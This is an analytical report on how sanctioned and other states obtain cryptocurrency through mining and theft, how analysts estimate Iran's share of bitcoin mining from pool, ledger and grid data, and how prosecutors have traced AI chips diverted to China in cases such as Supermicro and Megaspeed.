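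The central bank also started a programme in 2024 that lets exporters and importers make cross-border payments in cryptocurrency (Abay, 2026, *Russia bans cryptocurrency mining in Moscow, Kursk*). That December, finance minister Anton Siluanov said on state television that companies were already using bitcoin from Russian miners in foreign trade, officially admitting what Western governments had suspected. He did not say how much they had spent or on what.

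Since then the government has mainly restricted mining. In January 2025 it banned mining until 2031 in ten regions, most of them in the North Caucasus and occupied Ukraine, and a few months later it added the south of Irkutsk, where cheap hydropower had attracted much of the industry. The latest ban covers Moscow, the surrounding region and part of Kursk from 15 August 2026 to the end of 2032. Mail.ru's *Майнинг вне закона* quotes the government resolution, which also forbids taking part in a mining pool. The government imposed each ban because generating or grid capacity was short. A government that relied on mined coins to get around sanctions would be unlikely to close its best mining region, so the coins are probably more a convenience for Russian traders than a necessity for the state.

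### North Korea

North Korea gets most of its cryptocurrency by stealing it. The current official figures come from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 countries that took over the work of a United Nations panel after Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in 2024. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea likely stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency last year* (2026), an American official said in January that the team had found thefts of more than $1.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and probably over $2 billion in the whole year. He called the figures a conservative estimate.

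North Korea could not have earned $2 billion from mining in a year. At $54 of revenue per megawatt-hour, that would take 37 million megawatt-hours, and South Korean estimates put the country's entire electricity output at roughly 25 million a year. Even if all of it went to mining, the revenue would fall about a third short.

CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* reports that TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm, attributed $643 million of thefts to North Korea in the first half of 2026, mostly from two decentralised finance platforms (financial services that run as software on a blockchain). By 30 October, TRM Labs had raised its total for the year to $7.4 billion, according to its *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. Nearly all of the increase came from a single theft of about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, an amount that a 100 MW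 mining farm would take 135 years to earn. Most of the money left the exchange within about 20 minutes.

The thieves can't spend everything they stole, because the companies that issue stablecoins (tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for dollars) can block stolen ones. Together with the operators of one blockchain, these companies froze nearly $2.7 billion after the theft. TRM Labs estimates that the thieves still hold $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer and can't be frozen. That would buy about 77,000 AI chips at the manufacturer's price. The chips would draw 100 to 200 MW continuously, and North Korea's average electricity output is under 3,000 MW. North Korea's obstacles are therefore laundering the money, finding a seller and keeping the servers powered, and a mining programme would help only with the laundering.

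Mining can help with sanctions evasion because new coins have no history for investigators to trace. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in 2023 that a North Korean hacking group was using stolen cryptocurrency to rent hashrate from commercial services. The group paid with traceable coins and received newly mined ones, without running any machines in North Korea.

### Bhutan, Ethiopia and Pakistan

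Other governments have mined cryptocurrency, or tried to, without facing sanctions comparable to those on Iran or North Korea. Their reasons are commercial, because they have electricity they can't easily sell in another way and they need foreign currency.

Bhutan is the clearest example of a state that mines for itself. Its sovereign wealth fund, Druk Holding and Investments, mines with hydropower and keeps the coins, and in 2023 it announced an expansion with the Singapore mining company Bitdeer. The fund confirms that it mines, but outsiders have learned the size of its holdings mainly from the blockchain. In 2024 the analysis firm Arkham attributed addresses with about 13,000 bitcoins to Bhutan. The machines were a heavy expense for a small country, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) linked a fall in Bhutan's foreign reserves to importing them. A state has to spend hard currency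 on mining before it earns any, which is harder for one that sanctions have cut off from most of its trade.

In Ethiopia, miners keep the bitcoin they produce. Many are Chinese-backed companies that came for the country's new hydropower. The state utility, Ethiopian Electric Power, charges them a little over 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in foreign currency. At November's prices, it receives about $31 of the $54 that miners earn from each megawatt-hour, without having to buy machines or being exposed to the price of bitcoin. An Iranian utility that charges half a cent per kilowatt-hour receives $5 per megawatt-hour. In 2025, Ethiopian Electric Power stopped accepting new miners because it had no more power to spare.

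Pakistan pays power stations for capacity even when nobody uses it. In May 2025 its finance ministry set aside 2,000 MW for bitcoin mining and AI data centres, without saying how much each would get. The IMF, which lends to Pakistan, objected to subsidised electricity for miners that summer, so the announcement is not evidence that 2,000 MW of computers are running. Still, it is unusual for a government to offer the same power so directly to both industries. Under the American rules of 2023, AI chips for Pakistan need an export licence, but mining machines don't. A building that draws on this allocation could therefore raise the question of whether it holds diverted AI chips, even though the mining programme is legal.

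State mining is therefore a poor indicator of sanctions evasion. Iran and Ethiopia both turn surplus or cheap power into something they can sell abroad. Iran differs in the legal position of its buyers and the use of the proceeds, neither of which can be seen at a mining farm.

### What the coins have bought

Public records say much more about how states get cryptocurrency than about how they spend it. The best documented uses are these:

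| Income | Use | Did it come from mining? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's first official import order in cryptocurrency, August 2022: $10 million (Lob) | Imports; goods not named | Not stated |
| Stablecoins obtained by Iran's central bank through Nobitex: hundreds of millions of dollars (U.S. Treasury) | Supporting the Iranian currency | Not stated; nobody mines stablecoins |
| Russian companies' payments since 2024 | Foreign trade; goods not named | At least some, according to Siluanov |
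| Bhutan's sales of coins | Civil servants' pay | Yes |
| North Korea's thefts: over $2 billion in 2025 (Korea JoongAng Daily) | Procurement and weapons programmes | No |

Only Bhutan's row connects mined coins to a specific expense. Iran had a law designed to turn mined coins into imports, but its $10 million order may not be an example, because Lob describes the currency only as unspecified. The stablecoins could have come from trades that began with a licensed miner's bitcoin, from oil revenue, or from ordinary Iranians' savings.

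Oil sales are a likely source of much of the state's cryptocurrency. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* describes a broker in the United Arab Emirates who had processed over $100 million in cryptocurrency payments for the Guards' oil sales since 2023. That total is more than the licensed mining sector would earn in a year at its 2021 size.

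There are also signs that the import scheme has worked badly. Middle East Forum cites the secretary-general of the Iran-Qatar chamber of commerce, who said that Iranian merchants would have to send money to the Emirates and convert it to cryptocurrency there, losing 20 per cent in the process. Merchants would not need to do this if the central bank had plenty of mined coins to distribute.

None of these entries is a purchase of AI chips or any other computing hardware. The Treasury's August notice does describe an old method that Iran's military uses to buy restricted technology. Trading companies in Hong Kong and mainland China obtained an accelerometer, laser optics and laboratory equipment. Four other Hong Kong companies, some of which also move money for sanctioned Iranian exchange houses, each transferred tens of thousands of dollars to pay for such goods. The Treasury doesn't trace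 that money to its origin.

Private miners have bought AI chips openly. In 2023 the Australian bitcoin miner Iris Energy, now called IREN, bought 248 H100s for about $10 million. It could order them legally and wanted its shareholders to know. A sanctioned state that spent its mining income the same way would have good reason to hide the purchase, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that no such state has done this.

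## Measuring a country's mining from network, ledger and grid data

Estimates of Iran's share of world bitcoin mining just before the 2026 war range from under 1 per cent to almost 10 per cent. The low estimates are based mainly on data from mining pools, and the high ones come from the officials who run Iran's electricity grid. Blockchain analysts publish larger dollar figures, but those cover all cryptocurrency use in the country.

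### Miners' internet addresses

A machine in a mining pool stays connected to the pool's server, so the pool has an internet address for each member. Most addresses belong to providers in known countries, which lets the pool sort its hashrate by country. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) has used such data for its Mining Map since May 2020. Cambridge Judge Business School says the map comes from an exclusive partnership with several large pools.

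CCAF's *Methodology* explains that each pool adds up its members' hashrate by country and sends CCAF only the totals. The researchers check these totals against public data, combine them and apply the resulting country shares to the whole network. They assume that an IP address shows where a machine is and that participating pools resemble the rest.

Only three or four pools took part at any time, with 32 to 38 per cent of world hashrate between them, and most were originally Chinese. For the first four months of 2020 the map gave Iran 3.4 per cent of world mining, sixth in the world, as Sykes reported. The pools then covered 37 per cent of the network, so Iran's true share was

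$$s = 0.37\,s_{\text{in}} + 0.63\,s_{\text{out}}$$

where $s_{\text{in}}$ is its share inside those pools (3.4 per cent) and $s_{\text{out}}$ its share everywhere else. The map sets the two equal. If no Iranian miner used another pool, the true share was 1.3 per cent. If Iranians were twice as common in the other pools, it was 5.5 per cent. The low end is somewhat more likely, because Chinese companies had invested in Iranian farms and would probably have used Chinese pools.

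Miners can bias the map the other way by masking their location with a virtual private network (VPN), so that the pool sees an address in another country. If half of Iran's miners did this, the map would show half of Iran's true share and credit the rest to other countries. CCAF found persistently high shares in Germany and Ireland, where its researchers know of no significant mining.

China's 2021 mining ban made it possible to check the map. That April, the map had put China's share of the network's hashrate at 46 per cent. By early July the network had lost about half its hashrate, so the map had been roughly right for the largest country. It then showed China's share as effectively zero in July and August, but more than 20 per cent in September. Miners could hardly have built that much capacity in a month, so many had probably kept running behind foreign IP addresses. The map may therefore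 have missed up to a fifth of the world's mining for two months.

CCAF expects location masking to matter only moderately in normal times, because rerouting traffic slows the connection and makes machines waste work on blocks that someone else has already found. However, an extra tenth of a second in every ten minutes costs a miner only one six-thousandth of his income. CCAF makes an exception for miners with political or legal reasons to hide, which includes most miners in Iran. Unlicensed miners are hiding from Tavanir, and licensed ones may need to hide from pools that obey American sanctions.

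CCAF's table of participating pools ends in January 2022. More recent country figures mostly come from Luxor's Hashrate Index, which combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the spread of firmware (the machines' built-in software), according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*. Its pre-war estimate for Iran was about 9 exahashes per second (an exahash is 1,000 petahashes), or 0.8 per cent of the network. Luxor is an American company and can't legally sell to Iranians, so it presumably knows less about their machines than about anyone else's, and that alone could make the estimate too low.

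### Coins on the ledger

The first transaction in every bitcoin block pays the miner or pool that produced it. Pools usually add a tag with their name, so anyone can estimate what each pool earns. Pools then pay their members, so an address that receives small, regular payments from a pool probably belongs to a miner. The ledger doesn't record the miner's country.

Analysts work out who owns an address indirectly. Spending coins requires a secret key for each address, so if one transaction spends coins from several addresses, those addresses usually have the same owner. Analysts group addresses this way and then look for something that identifies the group. They might make a small deposit at an exchange and watch where it goes, or match an address to a sanctions notice, a court file or a leak. This method reveals miners who send their coins to an Iranian exchange, but it probably misses those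 whose pool pays straight into an account at a foreign exchange.

In late 2025 Babak Zanjani, an Iranian businessman under US sanctions, leaked documents online that listed the cryptocurrency addresses of Iran's central bank. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, needed this leak to begin tracing the bank's money. It then followed the funds from a broker who bought stablecoins for the bank, through several services that move tokens between blockchains, and back to Iranian exchanges and addresses linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

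Chainalysis put Iran's total cryptocurrency activity in 2025 at $7.78 billion, in an analysis that Asia Times republished. Addresses it links to the Guards received more than $3 billion of this, up from $2 billion in 2024, and accounted for over half of what Iranian services received in the last quarter of the year. Chainalysis calls the $3 billion a lower bound because it leaves out two exchanges that the US sanctioned only in January 2026. Other firms' totals differ, and ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, gives a range of $8 billion to $11 billion.

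These totals are a poor guide to mining income, for several reasons:

- They measure money received, not money earned. If a trader moves $1,000 from one exchange to another and back, the exchanges can record $2,000 of receipts although nobody has earned anything.
- Much of the money is in stablecoins, which nobody mines. BeInCrypto's *Bitcoin Gets the Headlines, But Iran’s IRGC Runs on Something Else* reports that stablecoins do most of the work for the Guards.
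- They include oil sales, imports and the savings of ordinary Iranians, who were trying to escape inflation of 40 to 50 per cent.
- They can miss mining income entirely if the miner sells abroad.

Mining could account for only a small part of the $7.78 billion total. At 2025's typical bitcoin price of about $100,000, mining at 9 exahashes per second would have earned about $150 million in a year, or 2 per cent of the total. Even at Tavanir's 2,000 MW, mining would have earned $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion, or 14 to 21 per cent.

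Ledger data change quickly after events, but here too the changes reflect users' activity. TRM Labs found that Iranian crypto volume fell by 80 per cent after the first strikes of 2026 and attributed the drop to internet restrictions, according to The Block's *Iran's crypto volume plunges 80% but remains structurally sound* (2026). Chainalysis and Elliptic saw withdrawals jump over the same days. Experts quoted in Bloomberg's *Iran’s $7.8 Billion Crypto Market Draws Fresh Attention in War* (2026) thought that citizens might be moving savings to safety, the government might be making payments, or both.

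### Electricity use and raids

Mining machines draw the same amount of power all day, while a household uses more in the evening than at four in the morning, so a utility with modern meters can look for homes whose use is both high and flat. This fails if the miner connects ahead of the meter. The utility can then compare what a local transformer supplies with the sum of its customers' meters, because theft makes the gap larger than normal losses in the wires would. Inspectors can narrow the search with thermal cameras, since mining machines turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

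Factories are harder to screen because many of them run day and night even without mining. Ynet's *The black market drain* describes illegal Iranian mining farms on residential, agricultural and industrial connections. Akbar Hasan Beklou, head of Tehran province's power distributor, has said many pose as industrial businesses. According to Robinson, some farms were in mosques, which receive free electricity.

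The clearest measurement of how a mining crackdown affects electricity demand comes from Kuwait. In spring 2025 the authorities raided houses in Al-Wafrah, a farming district in the south. The electricity ministry said that about 100 homes there had been used for mining, some drawing 20 times as much power as a normal household, and that the district's consumption fell by 55 per cent after the raids. Demand in Kuwait normally rises at that time of year as people turn on their air conditioning, so the weather can't explain the fall. The percentage wouldn't carry over to a whole country, though, because Al-Wafrah is a small district that had an extreme concentration of miners.

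Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that Tenaga Nasional, the national utility, had found 13,827 premises mining with stolen power since 2020 and had lost about $1.1 billion. At roughly 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that loss equals a constant draw of about 220 MW. Hashrate Index puts all of Malaysia at 6 exahashes per second, which needs 120 to 180 MW. The two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, though they don't measure quite the same thing. In Iran, the estimate from the utility, Tavanir, is about ten times what the network data imply, so either Hashrate Index misses much of the mining there for reasons specific to Iran or Tavanir's estimate is far too high.

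Iranian officials' figures for mining don't agree well. According to Iran International, Mohammad Allahdad, a deputy director of Tavanir, said that mining used nearly 2,000 MW, about 5 per cent of national consumption. CoinGeek quotes Beklou's estimate of 1,400 MW and 427,000 machines, 95 per cent of them illegal. Press reports later gave 427,000 as the number of machines the war had taken offline. They almost certainly took that number from Beklou's estimate for the whole country, which explains why it was so hard to reconcile with a loss of 7 exahashes per second. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts that loss at tens of thousands of machines.

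Ordinary people could be running as many as 700,000 mining machines. Raids by the utility Tavanir have found an average of 18 machines per site, so that many would need about 39,000 houses and workshops, which is possible in a country of 90 million people. An activist in the mining sector, quoted on the website Iroon, argues that neither citizens nor private companies have enough electricity to run and cool them all. The activist may be right about the largest farms. Robinson mentions one in the Rafsanjan special economic zone that was reportedly built with a "military organization", and such a site would be unlikely to appear in Tavanir's raid statistics.

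The sites that inspectors find have become smaller. Unlock Blockchain reported in 2021 that Iran had shut down 1,620 illegal mining farms in 18 months, which together used 250 MW, an average of 154 kW each. The average in Tavanir's records since March 2020 is 63 kW. Either the raids caught the big farms first or miners learned to split their operations into smaller sites.

Seizure counts give neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, because they leave out miners who were never raided and raids that found nothing. Tavanir says it has seized about 291,000 machines and that more than 500,000 are still running. If both figures are right, it has caught at most 37 per cent of the machines in six years, and a smaller share if miners replaced the ones they lost.

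False alarms matter because miners are rare. Suppose a utility has 10 million customers, 10,000 of them miners, and its software flags 90 per cent of the miners and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 9,000 miners and about 100,000 other customers, so if police raided them all, about eleven in twelve raids would find no mining. The utility therefore has good reason to check the transformer, use a thermal camera or ask a neighbour before involving the police.

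### Elliptic's 2021 estimate

The most quoted estimate of Iranian mining combines network and grid data. In May 2021 Robinson of Elliptic put Iran at 4.5 per cent of world mining, with revenue near $1 billion a year and electricity use equivalent to 10 million barrels of oil. He used Cambridge's pool data up to April 2020 and a January 2021 statement by Iran's state power company that miners were using up to 600 MW. He doesn't say how he weighted the two, but the numbers can be reconstructed.

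Cambridge originally put the network's 2021 consumption at 104 terawatt-hours, which is a constant draw of 11.9 gigawatts. Iran's 600 MW would be 5.1 per cent of that. The pool data gave 3.4 per cent, so the 4.5 per cent figure lies between the two. The pool and electricity figures would agree exactly if Iranian machines used 50 per cent more electricity per guess than the world average, which is quite plausible where power is so cheap.

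With a 4.5 per cent share of mining, Iran would have received about 14,800 of that year's new coins, plus roughly a tenth more in fees. The coins and fees together would have been worth $930 million at the early May price of about $57,000 a coin, but $650 million at the price of about $40,000 when Robinson published on 21 May.

Running 600 MW of mining for a year takes 5.3 million megawatt-hours. Generating that from 10 million barrels of oil requires 0.53 megawatt-hours per barrel, which a power station gets if it turns 31 per cent of the oil's heat into electricity. Robinson equates 10 million barrels to about 4 per cent of Iran's oil exports in 2020. On his figures, mining earned nearly $100 for each barrel burned, compared with about $30 at the prices of November 2026.

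The arithmetic is correct, but Robinson's input of 600 MW may be too low. Sykes reported a few days later that 85 per cent of Iranian mining was unlicensed. Tavanir counted 209 MW of licensed farms at the time. If those farms were the other 15 per cent, the total was about 1,400 MW, more than twice Robinson's figure.

In January 2021, Iran's government gave its own figure of $660 million a year. Iran International's *Iran Uses Crypto Mining To Lessen Impact Of Sanctions, Study Finds* compares it with Elliptic's and calls them not very far apart. The government's figure is lower in dollars but implies more mining than Elliptic's. Bitcoin cost only about $35,000 that January, so $660 million was worth nearly 19,000 coins, compared with about 16,000 in Robinson's estimate.

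Dollar figures from different years differ mostly because the price of bitcoin changed. The table therefore values every estimate at the prices of late November 2026, when miners worldwide were earning about $9.8 billion a year. It converts megawatts to guesses per second at 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses.

| Estimate for Iran | Data | Share of world mining | Annual income at November 2026 prices |
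|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, early 2020 | Pool addresses | 3.4% | $330 million |
| Robinson, May 2021 | Pool addresses and 600 MW | 4.5% | $440 million |
| Allahdad, 2025 | Grid: 2,000 MW | 6–10% | $630–950 million |
| Beklou, before the war | Grid: 1,400 MW | 4–7% | $440–660 million |
| Hashrate Index, January 2026 | Pools, sales, firmware: 9 EH/s | 0.8% | $80 million |
| Hashrate Index, mid-2026 | Pools, sales, firmware: 2 EH/s | 0.2% | $19 million |

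Yellow's *Iran's Bitcoin Mining Share Is Shrinking* gives a range of 2 to 5 per cent for Iran's share of Bitcoin mining in early 2026, down from a peak of 7.5 per cent in 2021, and adds that some experts put it below 1 per cent.

### Internet shutdowns and the war as tests

If Iran has 5 per cent of the world's hashrate and all its machines stop, world hashrate should fall by 5 per cent. This sounds like an easy test, but nobody measures world hashrate directly. Analysts infer it from how fast new blocks appear, and blocks appear at random. Over a period with $N$ expected blocks, the random error is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a fall of size $d$ to be twice as large as that error, the period must contain

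$$N = \left(\frac{2}{d}\right)^2 \text{ blocks}$$

At 144 blocks a day, a 10 per cent fall takes about three days to detect, a 5 per cent fall takes 11 days, and a 1 per cent fall takes nine months.

After the strikes of 28 February 2026, social media posts claimed that the war could remove 5 per cent of world hashrate. Yellow reported that the network had shown little reaction, citing estimated hashrate of 986 exahashes per second that day, 1,130 the next and just under 1,000 after that. But miners can't install 144 exahashes per second of capacity overnight, so those swings are mostly chance and could have hidden a 5 per cent loss.

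Iran cut its internet connections from 18 to 25 June 2025, during the war with Israel. Mining machines can't do useful work without a connection to their pool, so they should have stopped drawing power. Tavanir says national demand fell by 2,400 MW and attributes this to more than 900,000 illegal machines going offline. But its estimate for all mining at the time was nearly 2,000 MW, so even by its own figures some of the fall had another cause. Air strikes had also closed businesses and driven many people out of Tehran.

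The network did slow down, and on 29 June bitcoin's regular adjustment made mining 7.5 per cent easier, a large change. Losing 2,400 MW for seven of the 15 days before it would explain 4 to 6 percentage points of that change, while losing the 7 exahashes per second that Hashrate Index attributed to Iran in mid-2025 would explain less than half a point. This seems to support Tavanir, but American miners, who have far more hashrate, were switching off in a heatwave during the same fortnight, and that could account for the whole change.

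The shutdown may also have missed the miners of most interest, those with military partners. According to the Internet Society, many Iranian networks stayed visible in global routing data while services inside them became unreachable from outside. Mining needs very little data, so a farm with an exempted connection or a satellite terminal could have kept running, and farms with military partners would be likely candidates for both.

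The next shutdown came in January 2026. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* shows traffic falling by nearly 90 per cent in half an hour on the evening of 8 January and reaching effectively zero within two more hours. Such an abrupt start makes this shutdown a good test for the grid operator, which can compare electricity demand just before and just after. A sudden drop of 2,000 MW in demand that evening, beyond the usual evening pattern, would be much stronger evidence than a fall spread over a week of air strikes.

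**The war of 2026.** Philpot reports that the 30-day average of world hashrate fell from 1,066 to 1,004 exahashes per second (EH/s) between the first and second quarters. Iran's estimated loss of 7 EH/s is about a ninth of that fall. If Iran had instead lost the 67 to 100 EH/s that 2,000 MW could produce, hashrate elsewhere would have had to rise, even though the price of bitcoin had just halved and Chinese enforcement was shutting farms in Xinjiang. In the following quarter, world hashrate fell by another 64 EH/s while Iran's stayed flat, so a fall of this size can happen without a loss in Iran.

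A higher share is possible only if idle machines replaced those of miners who dropped out. Philpot estimates that 252 exahashes' worth of older machines were idle because they no longer made money. Mining gets easier when miners drop out, so some of these machines could have come back. But many would have had to return while prices were very low, which is unlikely.

The internet shutdown explains the fall in Iran's hashrate at least as well as the unstable grid, which is Philpot's explanation. Iran was offline for 88 days, the longest national shutdown on record according to New Lines Magazine, and SBS's *'An old move'* put access at about 1 per cent of its pre-war level. Pool data would show a collapse then even if every power station were working. Iran's hashrate was still near 2 exahashes in June, when connections were returning, which is some evidence that the damage to the grid mattered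 too.

If losing the internet switched off nearly all of Iran's miners in June 2025, it should have done the same for most of the spring of 2026. Yet Tavanir, the utility, gave a figure of more than 2,000 MW for 2026. Either miners had found other connections or came back quickly afterwards, or Tavanir was repeating an old number.

Philpot found hashrate in the United Arab Emirates and Oman stable in the second quarter. It should have dropped when Iran went offline if hidden Iranian miners had been appearing on the map as Emirati or Omani. A pre-war share of 1 to 5 per cent fits this evidence better than either extreme, and would be worth $100 million to $490 million a year at November's prices.

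### AI chips in the same data

AI chips don't join mining pools or earn coins, so pool data contain nothing about them. Analysts could recognize a payment to a chip dealer on the ledger only if they had already identified the dealer's address, and the ledger wouldn't show whether the chips arrived.

National electricity figures are far too coarse to reveal a cluster of diverted AI chips. A 100 MW mining farm could buy a thousand chips with a year's income, and these would draw only 1.2 to 2.7 MW, while two Iranian officials' estimates of the country's mining load differ by 600 MW. A local meter is more useful. An AI cluster runs day and night, as mining machines do, so a utility looking for miners might well flag it, but inspectors would then have to recognise the hardware as AI chips.

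Mining needs an outside connection, but AI training can continue without one. A site that kept drawing constant power through Iran's 88-day internet blackout was therefore probably not an ordinary mining farm. It might have been an AI cluster, but a cold store or a mining farm with a satellite terminal would have produced the same meter readings.

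## Court cases and investigations of diverted AI chips

Most of what the public knows about particular shipments of diverted AI chips comes from criminal cases. Prosecutors can demand invoices, bank records and private messages, so they can often name the buyer, route and price. Mining data and electricity meters reveal none of these. Nearly all public cases concern chips bound for China.

### How diversion works, according to prosecutors

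Prosecutors describe much the same sequence in every case:

1. A customer in China wants chips that need an export licence, which the American government would probably refuse.
2. A company outside China, either a real business or a shell, places the order.
3. That company declares itself, or another permitted firm, as the end user.
4. The seller ships to the declared country, and intermediaries send the hardware on to mainland China or Hong Kong without a licence.

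By the last step, the seller has already made most of its checks, and the hardware is abroad and belongs to someone else. Each company can also hold genuine papers for its own part of the route, so the statement about the end user may be the only false document.

Courts outside the United States don't enforce American export law, so prosecutors there charge the same conduct under their own laws. Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the end user of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Singapore's law minister said servers with controlled chips appeared to have gone on to Malaysia. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for every export of high-performance American AI chips.

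### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in Taiwan. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Supermicro noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant.

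Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, when the US tightened its chip rules. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers that Supermicro could not sell to China without a licence. The servers went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, and a logistics firm repackaged and forwarded them to China.

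Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The figure prosecutors give for hardware that reached China is at least $510 million, and it covers only about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025. That hardware included servers with B200 and H200 chips. Press reports often describe the full $2.5 billion as smuggled. Prosecutors do accuse the three men of conspiring to divert all of it, but they can prove a conspiracy without showing that every server reached China.

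If Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 chips for the full $2.5 billion is right, $510 million bought about 16,000. That would be enough for a GPT-4-sized training run if one operator had them all. The three weeks came just after the Trump administration halted H20 exports. Epoch AI thinks the halt gave smugglers an extra incentive, and the timing is consistent with that, but Company-1 had already been buying for over a year.

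Each of the three defendants is at a different stage:

- **Sun** pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. They cover conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, as well as obstruction of justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he made an agreement with prosecutors, who haven't disclosed whether he will cooperate against the others. A judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.
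- **Liaw** pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial was due to start on 2 November. The court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could produce documents useful to the defence, as Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reported.
- **Chang** is a fugitive.

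Sun's plea covers only his own conduct. The claims about Liaw and Chang are still allegations, and the law presumes both men innocent. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports a maximum sentence of 20 years for the export-control count. Prosecutors also accuse Sun of helping stage non-working servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China.

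In August an inquiry led by Supermicro's board found no evidence that current members of senior management had known of the alleged scheme, as Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune. The finding does not cover Liaw, who had resigned from the board in March.

It is also unclear who received the servers. Tom's Hardware reports that they went through a company in Thailand to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware. Press accounts of the indictment mention only unnamed customers in China.

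### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, has imported more hardware than Company-1 bought, but the evidence that it diverted any is much weaker. Crypto News Navigator reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 processors, worth at least $4.6 billion (about $34,000 each), between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. The figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records.

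Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised by Epoch AI, implies that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. Even 20,000 chips would be worth $680 million, more than the shipments prosecutors have traced to China in the Supermicro case. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials had also noticed that the imports didn't match the capacity of the data centres Megaspeed disclosed.

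A gap of this kind can have innocent causes:

- **Incomplete inspections.** Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate that employees who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian sites in 2025 got the impression that their hosts "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits chips smuggled to China at Senate hearing* carries the remark. A chip that Nvidia's staff didn't see may still have been in the building.
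- **Storage.** A company that buys chips faster than it can get power for them has to keep some in a warehouse.
- **Double counting.** If a server enters Malaysia and later moves to Indonesia, both countries' customs records can include it as an import.
- **Legal transfers.** Megaspeed could have moved or sold some chips to a permitted user elsewhere.

Investigators can test each of these explanations with serial numbers, warehouse inventories and resale invoices. The unopened boxes make smuggling a more likely explanation, but investigators can't tell from them how many chips are missing, if any.

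Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. An Nvidia spokesperson said that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to MEXC. But C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, uses Megaspeed as an example of opaque corporate ownership. Megaspeed also leases computing capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, which Nvidia's spokesperson called permitted cloud activity. Chinese engineers could therefore have used Megaspeed's chips legally without any chip leaving Malaysia.

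The American investigation of Megaspeed has been slow. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that it began in 2024, that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped its sales, BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, a list of firms that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS will refuse their licence applications by default.

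BIS listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any diversion had taken place. A government committee can list a company on the basis of risk, without proving a crime as a prosecutor must. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes two weeks of public criticism from senators and the Treasury secretary before the decision. That pressure may explain the timing better than any new evidence does.

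### Other cases, 2025 and 2026

The first American conviction for diverting AI chips came in Texas in November 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100s and H200s. They had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

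One of Hsu's early shipments left for Singapore on 25 November 2024 and then went to Hong Kong. In February 2025, Commerce agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta. The supplier was Lenovo's American server business. According to The Wire China, the court documents give no indication that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo says Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork.

American authorities arrested Stanley Yi Zheng in March 2026. Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English surrendered three days later. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 English placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, and that the three men presented the buyers as Thai. The deal failed because of a supplier's compliance checks, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are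 being smuggled*, reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

Kelly allegedly drafted a message seeking buyers who needed Nvidia chips for "AI, cloud, bit mining etc." Chip cases rarely mention mining, and this one does so only in a sales pitch; an H100 would be a poor choice for mining bitcoin.

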